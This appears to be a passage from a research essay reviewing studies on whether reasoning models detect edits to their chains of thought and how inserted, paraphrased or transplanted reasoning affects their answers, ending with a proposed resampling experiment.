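Models rarely report noticing edits to their reasoning. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, edited half of the traces of four large open-weight models and asked each model whether its trace had been changed. Accuracy was usually a little above chance, even when the researchers had deleted the second half of a trace or swapped in another model's. Without a warning that edits were possible, the models did no better than chance. But *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) notes that models tend to answer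 yes to such questions, which would push accuracy towards 50% and could hide some ability to detect changes.

A model can also react to foreign text without reporting it as foreign. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) disrupted correct reasoning traces with false statements, random characters or Wikipedia passages and let the models continue. The models expressed doubt, with words such as "Wait", far more often, and most still reached the correct answer nearly every time. Paraphrasing a trace kept its content but removed much of the doubt, and it lowered accuracy more consistently than the other changes did. The style of a trace can therefore affect the outcome, and coding a trace only for its content would miss this effect.

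von Recum and colleagues also let one model continue another's reasoning from 30% of the way through. QwQ-32B, the strongest of three models, solved 97–99% of the problems no matter whose trace it continued, and the weakest solved 65–68%. Applying Chen and colleagues' calculation to the nine pairings attributes 99% of the variance to the model that continues and less than 1% to the source of the trace. The two studies give opposite answers because one forced an answer after a finished trace and the other left most of the reasoning still to do. The problems also had correct answers that all the models could find, which makes recovery easier than it would be in a moral dilemma.

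The objection is therefore strong against transplants between prompts or models and against handwritten sentences, but it doesn't apply to finished traces that the same model wrote for the same prompt, which are the ones that determine the reasoning share.

A researcher could test how one kind of content affects answers to the sibling question by cutting traces at a fixed early point, sampling 20 next sentences from each cut, and sorting them by whether they appeal to honesty. Comparing the final answers that follow the two groups within each cut would measure the effect of sentences the model itself writes at that point. With 50 traces and ten continuations per sentence, this takes 10,000 continuations for a single prompt.
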